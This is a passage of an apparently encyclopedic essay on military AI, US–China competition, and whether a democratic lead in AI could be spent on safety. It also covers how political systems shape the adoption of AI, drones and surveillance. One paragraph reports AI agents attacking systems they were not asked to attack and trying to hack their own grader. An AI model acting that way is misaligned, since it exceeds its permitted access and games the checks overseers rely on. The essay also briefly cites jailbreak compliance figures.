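# Military AI in democracies and autocracies, and whether a lead can be turned into safety

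## What is the claim that a democratic lead in AI can be turned into safety?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for intelligence, planning, targeting, cyber operations, logistics or weapons. Debate about it now centres on the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable general-purpose models, or frontier AI. Many people in American AI policy want the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China, and give safety as one reason. They argue that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down and make its systems safe, while a country in a close race will neglect safety. Spending the lead means giving up some or all of it to make AI safer.

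The argument usually divides the contenders into democracies and autocracies. In a democracy, voters can remove the government in competitive elections, and courts and a free press can restrain it between elections. Autocracies lack these checks. Real states differ by degree. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, scores nearly every country from 0 to 1 on how liberal and democratic it is, and many fall in the middle. A country's position can also change. Ukraine holds competitive elections in peacetime but postponed them under martial law after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

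Armed forces already use AI for routine work as well as for lethal operations. The Pentagon's Project Maven, begun in 2017, runs image-recognition software over drone video to pick out vehicles and people for intelligence. In 2025 the Pentagon hired the company Scale AI to build Thunderforge, which helps headquarters staff draft and war-game operations. The Israeli military has used a program called the Gospel to propose buildings to strike in Gaza. US Air Force maintenance crews have software that predicts which aircraft parts will soon fail. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, says that the Chinese military is buying models from the company DeepSeek for cyber operations and is also using them to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Maven, Thunderforge and the Gospel are decision-support systems, which analyse data and make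 proposals but leave the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. One example is Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it.

### Two kinds of safety and two kinds of lead

For an army, safety means that weapons work as intended and soldiers use them lawfully. The software can tell a tank from a school bus, someone has tested it, and an officer answers for the strike. A company training frontier models uses the word to mean keeping control of the model. Much of that work is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing AI development by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of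 2026 as an example of failure. In its account, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark counts today's military AI as "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals, because commanders do not want to lose control of their own technology. He worries about much more general systems, as does nearly everyone who wants to use a lead to improve safety. A country can manage its weapons well and still fail to control those systems, so a good record on weapons testing or civilian casualties is only weak evidence that a democratic lead can be turned into safety.

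The word "lead" has a similar problem. A lead is the time a follower would need to match the leader's present capability, and that time can be quite different for a model in a data centre and a weapon in the field. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a lead matters in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length manuscript *Situational Awareness* (2024). The American-led coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. But that was a lead of 20 to 30 years in equipment that the troops already had: guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

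A few months' lead in frontier models has no effect on a battlefield until someone turns it into equipment. Anthropic expects that a government could field a new capability in targeting or hacking in "weeks, not years". That is believable for hacking, where the product is software, but much less so for drones. As Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?*, somebody still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the units and move everything to the theatre. Anthropic concedes part of this, warning that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to work sooner in its economy and security services.

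### From Aschenbrenner to the 2028 scenarios

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) makes the argument most plainly. He expected AI systems to take over AI research, sharply accelerating progress until it reached superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He thought a lead of one to three years at that stage could be as decisive as the coalition's lead in the 1991 Gulf War, perhaps enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before it could use them. The risk of losing control of AI would also be highest in this period, because developers would have to trust systems smarter than themselves. He therefore wanted the leader to be able to "cash in" part of its lead, for example by delaying for six months or by moving a large fraction of its compute (the processing power used to train and run models) to alignment research.

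Aschenbrenner cared so much about the size of the lead because it determines whether the leader can pause and still be ahead. If the rival continues at its own pace, a leader that is two years ahead can stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead. A leader that is only two months ahead would end up four months behind, and because it can see this coming, it probably won't stop. Even a long lead only helps if the leader can keep its secrets. Aschenbrenner thought American labs were so badly guarded that China could steal the key algorithms, or even a finished model, and eliminate a two-year lead before anyone could use it.

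He called the obvious alternative, a treaty, "fanciful", because if a few months' advantage could decide everything, each side would have an overwhelming reason to cheat with a secret crash programme. Cold War arms control was stable, in his view, because both sides still had thousands of warheads and cheating would have gained little. He argued that the United States should first pull clearly ahead, and then offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits in exchange for accepting safety rules and limits on proliferation.

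In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies take the lead in AI. He called this an "entente strategy", after the title of a forthcoming paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and share the benefits of AI with countries that backed it (the carrot). Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the deal than continuing to compete. Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy by itself, and feared it might favour autocracy, since better propaganda and surveillance are useful to autocrats. He therefore wanted democracies to have the upper hand, even if only for a time.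 The passage is about power and the spread of democracy. It does not mention slowing down for safety, and "scaling quickly" suggests the opposite.

Anthropic's May 2026 paper reintroduces safety into the argument. It mostly describes two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, the US government has tightened export controls, its legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. It has also disrupted distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale through fraudulent accounts. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so China gets the capabilities of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. In the bad scenario, the loopholes stay open, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China shifts the balance of power by adopting AI faster. Anthropic put the actual American lead in 2026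 at "at least several months".

The paper's case for safety is that if Chinese labs are close behind, companies on both sides will release models sooner and test them less, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is plausible, but in the paper's good scenario, the United States uses its long lead to set norms, deter aggression and gain leverage over Beijing, and no American company delays a model. A long lead over China removes one reason to hurry, but the American labs are also racing each other. Anthropic also has a commercial stake, because the measures it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors.

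The same reasoning appears outside the company. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends extending the American lead to allow more time for managing risks and to gain leverage in negotiations. Amodei supplied the missing step in September 2026, when he proposed pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible.

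### The first critics

Tegmark answered the coalition strategy in the month it appeared, calling it a suicide race. He argued that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that both sides would lose massively if either finished this one, because developers are closer to building human-level AI than to knowing how to control it. He also argued that an American sprint would virtually guarantee a Chinese one. Tegmark wants each country to adopt binding safety standards out of self-interest, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. Companies could then develop AI tools that met the standards as fast as they liked, but human-level general AI would wait until someone could give quantitative guarantees that it was safe.

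This is a bigger problem for Amodei's 2024 version than for Aschenbrenner's. Racing all the way to the end is a bad plan if nobody has solved control by then, but racing to open a gap and then stopping short might still work. The gap would have to be longer than the time alignment needs, however, and nobody knows how long that is. Racing also brings the dangerous systems closer.

A reader commenting on Tegmark's essay identifies what may be the real disagreement, which is whether losing control of AI is more likely and more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule.

 

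People who mostly fear permanent authoritarian rule can accept a faster race in order to win it, but those who mostly fear loss of control cannot, because winning does not help if no one can control the AI.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, asked in September 2026 what a lead in AI would be a lead in. He lists twelve candidates, including benchmark scores, cyber offence, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing, energy and the ability to fit AI into institutions, and different countries could lead in each. He thinks an advantage matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. If China could break into American weapons systems and the Americans could neither detect the attack nor recover from it, that would be serious, whatever the benchmark rankings were. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects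 that Amodei never shows how a better model would lead to military domination. He also points out that Amodei treats AI as something that may escape human control when discussing safety, but as an obedient instrument of the state when discussing China.

Bauschard's question also supports the case for slowing down. If the United States held back its frontier models for six months, the drones and missiles it already owned would still work as well. Using a lead in models to slow down may therefore weaken the military less than talk of "the AI race" implies, at least while models take time to become weapons.

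### The six premises

For a democratic lead to become safety, six things have to be true.

1. Democracies use AI more safely than autocracies. Otherwise safety gives no reason to care which of them leads. Anthropic's evidence is about companies: only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. In American government tests a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, against 8% for American models. That bears on misuse of commercial models and only loosely on armies. A writer in Current Affairs mocks the whole division into good democracies and bad autocracies. Amodei does not take good behaviour for granted either. His central demand in a January 2026 essay, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, was that democracies avoid uses of AI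 that make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

2. Democracies are ahead. In frontier models the United States is, by Anthropic's estimate. In robotics or manufacturing the answer may be different.

3. The lead is long enough. Amodei believes that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Yet he would let democracies slow down only by the length of their lead over China, and a lead of several months does not stretch to a year or two. Either the lead has to grow or China has to slow down as well.

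4. Whoever holds the lead will choose to spend it. President Trump has opposed slowing down on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports. Predictions about political choices of this kind deserve some suspicion. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, went back over the forecasts in *Situational Awareness* and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

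5. The time gained reduces risk. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the day could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a month of delay is worth more when the models are capable enough to study, and even then only if developers use it for safety work.

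6. The rival's response does not cancel the gain. Aschenbrenner admits in a footnote that a country falling behind would have a big incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters before the gap became permanent. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and argues that treating AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous race more likely. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* asks American readers to imagine China roughly six months ahead, with nobody sure of the true distance, and concludes that pushing to win would be a blunder even if the resulting AI stayed under control.

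A rival might also agree to slow down. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a "verified slowdown" in which the United States and China would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. If they could reach such a deal without a long American lead, the safety argument for building that lead would be much weaker.

Some of these premises can be partly true. A four-month lead allows less time for safety work than a twelve-month lead, but it allows some, and a rival's response might cancel only half of the gain. The argument depends more strictly on the leader choosing to use its lead for safety. If the leader uses all of its lead to build better weapons or gain market share, a two-year lead adds no more alignment work than a two-week lead.

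## Does a country's political system predict how its military adopts AI?

A six-month American lead in frontier models is worth less if autocracies generally get AI to their troops faster than democracies do, as Anthropic fears China might, and more if democracies are faster. If autocracies are faster, the United States can also give up less of that lead for safety. There are plausible arguments for both possibilities and some statistics, but most of the statistics cover police cameras and drones, which are easier to count than military software.

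### The arguments for each side

The usual argument that autocracies have an advantage begins with central direction. A ruler who does not have to win elections can make AI a national priority, keep paying for it for a decade, and order companies to work with the army even if their employees object. The ruler can also give those companies data that a democracy would have to keep private, and can ignore public opposition.

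Decent evidence supports the point about data, at least for China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) summarise their earlier research on Chinese facial-recognition companies in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. A company hired by a police department could gain access to government data, such as street-camera video, and train its algorithms on it. Companies that won such contracts developed more new products and became more likely to export. But video of civilians on Chinese streets, while useful to a security service looking for a face in a crowd, would do very little to help a navy recognise an American submarine by its sound.

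There are more arguments that democracies have the advantage. Researchers can publish and criticise each other's work, and the army can buy from the best of several competing private firms. An officer can report that a new system failed its trial without risking prison, and a lieutenant who sees something on a screen can act on it without asking a general. Voters also dislike casualties, which gives elected governments a reason to send machines in place of soldiers. The handbook chapter *Drone Proliferation in the Twenty-first Century* argues that drones make democracies in particular more willing to carry out targeted attacks on suspected militants, because they remove the risk to pilots. It adds that drones also appeal to autocracies because they are useful for domestic control.

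Several of these supposed advantages of one political system appear in countries with the other. France is a democracy with a highly centralised programme. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari et al., 2026), a preliminary comparison of six countries by student researchers, describes how the French armed forces ministry set up a single agency for defence AI in 2024. The ministry has since signed a framework agreement with the French company Mistral for models and software, and plans to invest €2 billion in defence AI by 2030. China has many competing private AI companies, including DeepSeek.

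### What an army needs before it can use AI

Political scientists who study how new weapons spread have mostly looked for causes other than elections. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory, which explains the spread of a military innovation by how much it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. A navy that wants an aircraft carrier has to pay for the ship and its aircraft and learn to run an airfield at sea, so very few navies have managed it. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require less reorganisation, so a poor country can get them if it is determined enough. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet older armed groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not take it up, while many younger groups did.

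Cost also depends on whether civilians want the same technology. Companies have already paid to train frontier models in the hope of selling them to businesses, so an army can use one for a small fraction of what it cost to make. On Horowitz's theory, the main remaining obstacle is reorganisation, and some uses of AI require much more of it than others. Software that predicts which aircraft part will fail barely changes anyone's job, but replacing a tank brigade with drone units ends careers, often those of the people who have to approve the change.

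Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) helps explain why some autocracies reorganise so badly. A ruler who fears a coup more than a foreign enemy promotes loyal officers over competent ones, restricts realistic training, keeps decisions at the top and discourages officers from sharing information with each other. These practices make a coup harder, but they also make the army worse at complicated operations. Talmadge compared two authoritarian states, North and South Vietnam. The North's leaders had little fear of a coup and their army fought well, while most of the South's army did not. Iraq's army improved late in its war with Iran, after Saddam Hussein relaxed some of these controls.

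Talmadge's theory therefore distinguishes among autocracies as well as between autocracies and democracies. China's purges of senior officers make it hard to say which kind of autocracy it is. Applied to AI, the theory suggests that a ruler who fears a coup would want to avoid a decision-support system that pools data from every service and shows it to junior commanders, and so might be slow to adopt shared targeting software. The same ruler might be very keen on autonomous weapons, because a machine does not join a coup or refuse to fire on a crowd.

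In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay take an economic approach, treating AI as a cheap way to make predictions. They use "prediction" broadly to mean filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank or when an engine will fail. When something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as milk does when coffee gets cheaper. For prediction, those things are data and judgment. Judgment means deciding what one wants, such as how many civilian deaths would be too many for a given target.

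This argument gives four situations, depending on the quality of the data and the clarity of the goal. If the data are good and the goal is clear, as in much of logistics, an army can automate. If the data are good but people disagree about the goal, people and machines should work together. If the data are poor but the goal is clear, commanders will be tempted to automate too early. If the data are poor and the goal is unclear, people should decide. Combat tends to produce poor data, because the enemy tries to deceive and the next war may not resemble the last one.

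Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is about organisations in general, but it weakens the case that autocracies have an advantage in data. A large quantity of data doesn't help if it is about the wrong thing or if subordinates have falsified it. If officers are afraid to admit that their vehicles don't run, a model trained on their readiness reports will predict that the vehicles run. Honest reporting isn't guaranteed in democracies either. The American body counts in Vietnam are a well-known example of officers reporting what their superiors wanted to hear.

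Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), a study of whole economies, argues that the countries that gained most from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, were the ones that spread them widely, and that this took decades and many ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, spread machine tools through its factories and grew faster. Ding has also argued that China today is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, as the Soviet Union was.

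If Ding is right, a few months' lead in frontier models is a poor predictor of which army will use AI better in ten years. That depends more on whether an ordinary brigade has people who can keep the software running. His evidence comes from civilian industry, though, and armies may adopt technology differently. A general can order every unit to adopt a system by a set date. Procurement rules can also delay an army for years after private companies have adopted the same software, as American officers often complain.

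These scholars expect a political system to matter mainly through things other than elections, such as how honestly officers report or how much a ruler fears them. Simply comparing democracies with autocracies is therefore a rather blunt test, but it is the comparison for which data exist.

### Public opposition

The claim that autocracies face less public resistance is one of the few that researchers have tested directly on military AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Taiwan, the United States and six in Europe. They asked how appropriate six military uses of AI would be, from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

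People mostly leaned towards acceptance. The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but Britain was the only country where its average (3.89) fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Support was relatively high in China, but also in Taiwan, which is a democracy.

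The best predictor of support for military use of AI was believing that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on the use of force. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive, which surprised the researchers. They suggest some of these people expect rival countries to build military AI anyway and do not want their own country to lack it.

There may still be a modest difference between political systems. Kiss and Rosa García (2025) combined surveys from 47 countries and found that people in more democratic countries accept and trust AI less, even after controlling for population and knowledge of AI. The surveys covered AI in general, but general views of AI predict views of military AI well, so some of that distrust probably extends to military AI.

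China was the only autocracy in the nine-country survey, and Chinese respondents may have been careful about what they told a pollster. The original argument was also less about public opinion than about an autocrat's power to ignore objections that an elected government has to answer. But people in both kinds of country seem to have few objections to most military uses of AI. If public opinion slows democracies down, it will probably do so over fully autonomous weapons.

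### Surveillance systems

The best-known comparison of adoption is about police and security services. For a Carnegie Endowment (2019) report, Steven Feldstein looked for evidence of AI surveillance in 176 countries, using news stories, company documents and other public sources. He found facial recognition, "smart policing" or "smart city" platforms in at least 75 countries.

Liberal democracies were the most likely to use AI surveillance, at 51%, compared with 41% of both weaker democracies and autocracies that hold elections, and 37% of closed autocracies. Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, the map that goes with the index, explains that Feldstein sorted the countries by averaging three existing democracy ratings. A score of 8 or more made a country a liberal democracy, and a score below 2.5 made it a closed autocracy.

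Feldstein concluded that regime type was a poor predictor of whether a country adopted AI surveillance and that military spending was a better one. Of the 50 biggest military spenders, 40 (80%) used AI surveillance, compared with 35 of the other 126 countries (28%).

Total military spending largely reflects a country's size and wealth, so this result may have little to do with armies. Spending also depends partly on the political system. Brauner (2014) studied up to 112 countries between 1960 and 2000 and found that democracies spend a smaller share of GDP on their armed forces, and that regime type drives spending rather than the other way round. Blum (2020), in *Democracy's Third Wave and National Defense Spending*, estimated that becoming a democracy cut defence spending relative to GDP by about 10%. A political system could therefore affect adoption through the budget, and a comparison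 of countries with equal budgets would miss this effect. The effect is probably small, since a 10% cut is minor compared with the difference in size between the American and Omani economies.

A bigger problem is that the index records only whether a country uses AI surveillance at all. In 2017 Huawei gave the northern French town of Valenciennes a set of cameras and a command centre to show off its products. The index counts both France and China as users. IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry, objected in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that the comparison misjudged how much more China uses these systems than Western democracies do. Feldstein chose a yes-or-no measure because he thought there was too little information to score countries by how much they use AI surveillance, and he revised some parts of the index after hearing from IPVM.

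Secrecy could also distort the figures. An index built from public sources will find more AI surveillance in countries with a free press. Feldstein left out several countries where he had only anecdotal evidence, including Angola, Azerbaijan, Belarus and Turkmenistan. If those four use AI surveillance, his figures overstate the already small democratic advantage.

Beraja and colleagues started from Feldstein's sources and built a much larger data set of 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies averaged 18.2 import deals, while autocracies and weak democracies averaged 8.5. But the mature democracies' economies were typically about three times as large.

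To allow for this, the economists controlled for GDP and distance and compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as those in robotics and genomics. An autocracy or weak democracy was 3.8 percentage points less likely than a mature democracy to buy one of the other products from a given country. For surveillance AI, the difference shrank to about half a point. The paper describes autocracies and weak democracies as more likely to import surveillance AI, which is true relative to their other purchases, but they bought it about as often as mature democracies of the same economic size.

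Governments' reasons for buying surveillance AI do seem to differ by political system. Autocracies and weak democracies became more likely to import it from China in years of political unrest, but mature democracies did not. This evidence doesn't cover what governments buy at home, a serious gap for China and the United States, the two biggest exporters.

Researchers disagree about whether the United States and China choose their AI customers by political system. Unver and Ertan (2022), in *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, used three data sets on AI trade and found that regime type helps to explain American exports but not Chinese ones. Beraja and colleagues, however, found that Chinese surveillance AI goes disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, while American exports do not favor any type of regime.

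Much of the disagreement may come from the studies' different baselines. In the raw figures from Beraja and colleagues, American companies made three times as many deals per mature democracy as per autocracy or weak democracy (2.4 against 0.8). Chinese companies showed a weaker tilt the other way (1.6 against 2.2). This pattern is close to what Unver and Ertan describe. The American tilt disappears once one accounts for the United States selling most advanced products to rich countries, most of which are democracies. Unver and Ertan also found that GDP per capita and military spending were two of the strongest predictors of who buys American AI.

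### Armed drones

Drones are closer to the battlefield, although most of the armed drones in these studies were flown by remote control, with a person deciding when to fire. They are useful here mainly because scholars have studied their spread for longer.

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) compiled the first systematic data on which countries sought drones and found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed ones. They suggested that democracies and autocracies each had their own incentives to do so. Territorial disputes and terrorism also made countries more likely to seek drones, and technological capacity strongly predicted which countries got the most sophisticated models.

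*Who's prone to drone* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) used more years of data, from 1994 to 2019, and found a different pattern. Regime type had no significant effect up to 2010, but from 2011 non-democracies were significantly more likely both to pursue armed drones and to obtain them. The authors attribute this change to China's entry into the export market.

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020), in the *Foreign Affairs* article *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, counted only three countries with armed drones before 2011, the United States, Britain and Israel. All three are democracies, but three cases are too few to establish much about democracy. Another 18 countries obtained armed drones by 2019. According to the full article, reprinted in *Majalla*, 11 of the 18 bought from China, and nine of those 11 were non-democracies at the time. The United States exported armed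 drones only to France.

Overall, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in those years. They were only a little over four times as likely to pursue them, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site that covered the 2022 study. This is roughly what we would expect if non-democracies wanted drones more and also found them easier to get.

Autocracies found Chinese drones easier to get than American ones because of a 1987 export agreement, the Missile Technology Control Regime. It restricts sales of missiles that can carry more than 500 kilograms over more than 300 kilometres, and its members applied the same limits to large drones. The United States is a member but China is not, and China says the drones it exports fall just under the limits anyway. American policy from 2015 also required buyers to follow international law and not to use the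 drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people, while China attached fewer conditions.

So the seller's political system may have mattered most. An autocracy probably had similar motives and a similar army in 2005 and 2015, but by 2015 China was selling drones. The effect could also fade quickly. In July 2020 the Trump administration reinterpreted the 1987 rules to sell slower drones, such as the Reaper, more freely, and Turkey has also become a major supplier.

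Much the same could happen with military AI. A government that wants a complete targeting system from an American company needs the company's consent and often the US government's. But any government, democratic or autocratic, can download the better Chinese models.

### Counting military AI

Similar statistics on military AI itself barely exist. The *Global Military AI Tracker* (2026) lists military AI activity in 73 countries and a strategy or policy in 54 of them. But it includes only countries with documented activity, so it can't be used to compare adopters with non-adopters. It also leaves out the United States and China. It does suggest that by 2026 nearly every sizeable military was doing something with AI, so whether a country has adopted it at all no longer distinguishes it much from others.

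Policies vary more, and the advocacy group ARI has mapped those of 45 countries (MacKenzie, *ARI releases new map tool to track global AI defense policies*). They don't closely follow political systems either. Only 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on responsible military AI signed the joint declaration, according to Grantland and colleagues. The United States and China both declined to sign.

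A better study would measure how much each army uses AI and for what, and would compare countries of similar wealth. Even that study would leave out most of what matters for safety. Two armies could buy the same targeting software, and one might test it for a year and let operators overrule it, while the other connects it to its artillery in a week. The second army would look like the more successful adopter in every data set described here.

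To compare democratic and autocratic armies properly, a researcher would need to know how often the software picked the wrong target, how often operators rejected its suggestions, and what happened to the officers who reported mistakes. Armies seldom publish this information. Democracies are more likely to have journalists and courts that expose it, so a count of known failures would probably make democratic armies look worse than they are.

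## How are China and Russia bringing AI into their armed forces?

China and Russia are the autocracies whose armed forces most worry American planners, and they are adopting AI in very different conditions. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so the evidence about its military AI is mostly what its officers write and try to buy. Russia has been fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine since 2022, so evidence about its military AI also comes from crashed drones, which Ukrainian engineers regularly take apart.

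### Intelligentized warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) comprises all of China's armed forces, including the navy and air force, and answers to the Communist Party rather than the state. Its planners divide its modernisation into three overlapping phases. Mechanisation gave the PLA modern ships, tanks and aircraft. Informatization linked them through data networks, so that a destroyer can use radar data from a distant aircraft. Intelligentization adds AI to automate operations and help commanders decide. In what China calls intelligentized warfare, software on the destroyer might identify which radar contact was an American aircraft carrier and suggest when to fire on it.

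Chinese strategists expect future wars to be contests between networks. They want to paralyse an enemy by striking the communications, sensors and command posts that hold its forces together, and they hope AI will find the weak points faster than staff officers can. Decision-support systems are central to these plans, according to FPRI (2025), an American foreign-policy institute. It adds that even the PLA's newspaper has published doubts about whether autonomous decision-making can cope with the confusion of real combat.

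In July 2026 Chinese leader Xi Jinping told the PLA to step up its use of AI, autonomous systems and unmanned equipment and to build an "intelligent military system" by 2027, according to OECD's *China Accelerates AI Integration in Military Modernization* (2026). That entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards is a machine-written summary of a news article, so it is poor evidence for Xi's exact words. The general direction is easier to confirm because the PLA has been advertising for the technology it wants.

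### Thousands of purchase requests

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. All three researchers work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The PLA posts these requests openly because it wants offers from commercial companies that have never worked with it. China's state arms makers have struggled with this kind of technology.

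The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick the AI-related notices out of a larger collection, and the model translated them into English. The researchers then read a large subset and checked the original Chinese where it mattered. Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes data storage, virtual reality and smart manufacturing, so not all 9,000 requests are for AI systems.

Many of the requests are aimed at American strengths. The PLA wants software to recognise submarines from sonar recordings, predict underwater temperatures (which affect how sonar works) and calculate satellites' orbits precisely enough to track and perhaps target them. In separate notices, it requests a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and help spotting camouflaged soldiers.

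American doctrine breaks targeting into six steps, from finding a target to assessing the damage after a strike. Most of the Chinese targeting requests deal with the first three steps (finding, identifying and tracking), and a few deal with damage assessment. This doesn't show that the PLA wants machines to search and people to shoot, because the sample contains no major weapons systems and the researchers left most drones and robots for later papers. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article by the same researchers based on three years of these documents, reports that the PLA is also developing drone swarms that can identify targets, track them and coordinate attacks.

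The researchers found no close American counterpart to some of the PLA's requests. The PLA wants systems that follow world news, predict social unrest and identify the political views of foreign populations. One notice describes a library of video, audio and images in at least ten languages for making deepfakes, with tools for swapping faces in a video. China already runs cruder operations of this kind. During military exercises around Taiwan in May and October 2024, it used accounts impersonating Taiwanese citizens to exaggerate the PLA's abilities, according to the Pentagon's annual report on China, as quoted by DefenseScoop (2025).

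The PLA is also buying AI that could be used to monitor its own people. One request is for a tool that recovers deleted data from phones and checks payment records for signs of gambling. Another is for a tool that screens the online activity of thousands of people, including their use of software to get around China's internet controls. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the targets were soldiers, civilians or someone else, but say they may include PLA personnel.

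Many of the contracts are small and allow only three to six months for delivery. This suggests the PLA is trying many things cheaply and expects some to fail, which is a sensible way to buy software. Many notices exclude newer firms by requiring bidders to have been in business for at least three years. The notices don't show whether a product worked or whether any unit adopted it. The researchers also withheld references to individual documents, which are no longer online, so outsiders cannot easily check their reading.

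Every large army is buying decision-support software, but the Georgetown researchers think China's leaders also want it because they do not trust their officers' judgment. Few of them have seen combat, and the leadership worries that a fast-moving war would overwhelm them. Software that anticipates the enemy's movements and proposes responses might make up for some of that inexperience. The researchers fear that the PLA will be tempted to use it as a substitute for good officers rather than an aid to them.

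This account of the leaders' motives is plausible, but it isn't based on the purchase requests. A request for planning software would look the same whether the military thought its officers were incompetent or overworked.

Several of the requested systems would draw on news and social media, where an enemy can plant false signals. If the software misclassified an online hoax as preparations for an attack, and an inexperienced commander trusted the result, a crisis could escalate without either government intending it.

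### DeepSeek, Qwen and Zhipu

The Chinese military is also adopting the same language models that businesses use. The Georgetown collection includes requests for models from DeepSeek, a company founded in 2023. In October 2025 Reuters reported on a study by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, of how the Chinese military and police use DeepSeek. Reuters also searched purchase notices and patents itself, and found PLA affiliates seeking and using chips made by the Chinese company Huawei (Taipei Times, 2025). It could not verify all the notices Jamestown had seen.

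The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a longer investigation in November 2026. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the military purchasing records in that investigation. In an October 2024 notice, the military sought models from Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, to run on a military office network. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen, the model family of the internet company Alibaba. In a notice dated 10 July, the military specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a practice network for hackers, and called for the model to support "intelligent attack".

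The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. They inferred from this, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit have a line of communication, but did not report what was discussed. They identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, meaning the files needed to run them. The PLA can therefore install DeepSeek on its own servers without asking the company, so a notice that names the model is not evidence that the company is helping. The visits to Zhipu would be better evidence of cooperation if more were known about them.

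Open weights also shorten the delay between a laboratory's success and military use, at least in hacking. The committees cite an American developer's finding in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A PLA unit could start using such a model within days of its release.

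In its notices, the PLA has also requested chips made by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. The Georgetown researchers have cited these requests to argue for tighter controls, most directly in McFaul and Bresnick's post *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

### What the army's newspaper tells its officers

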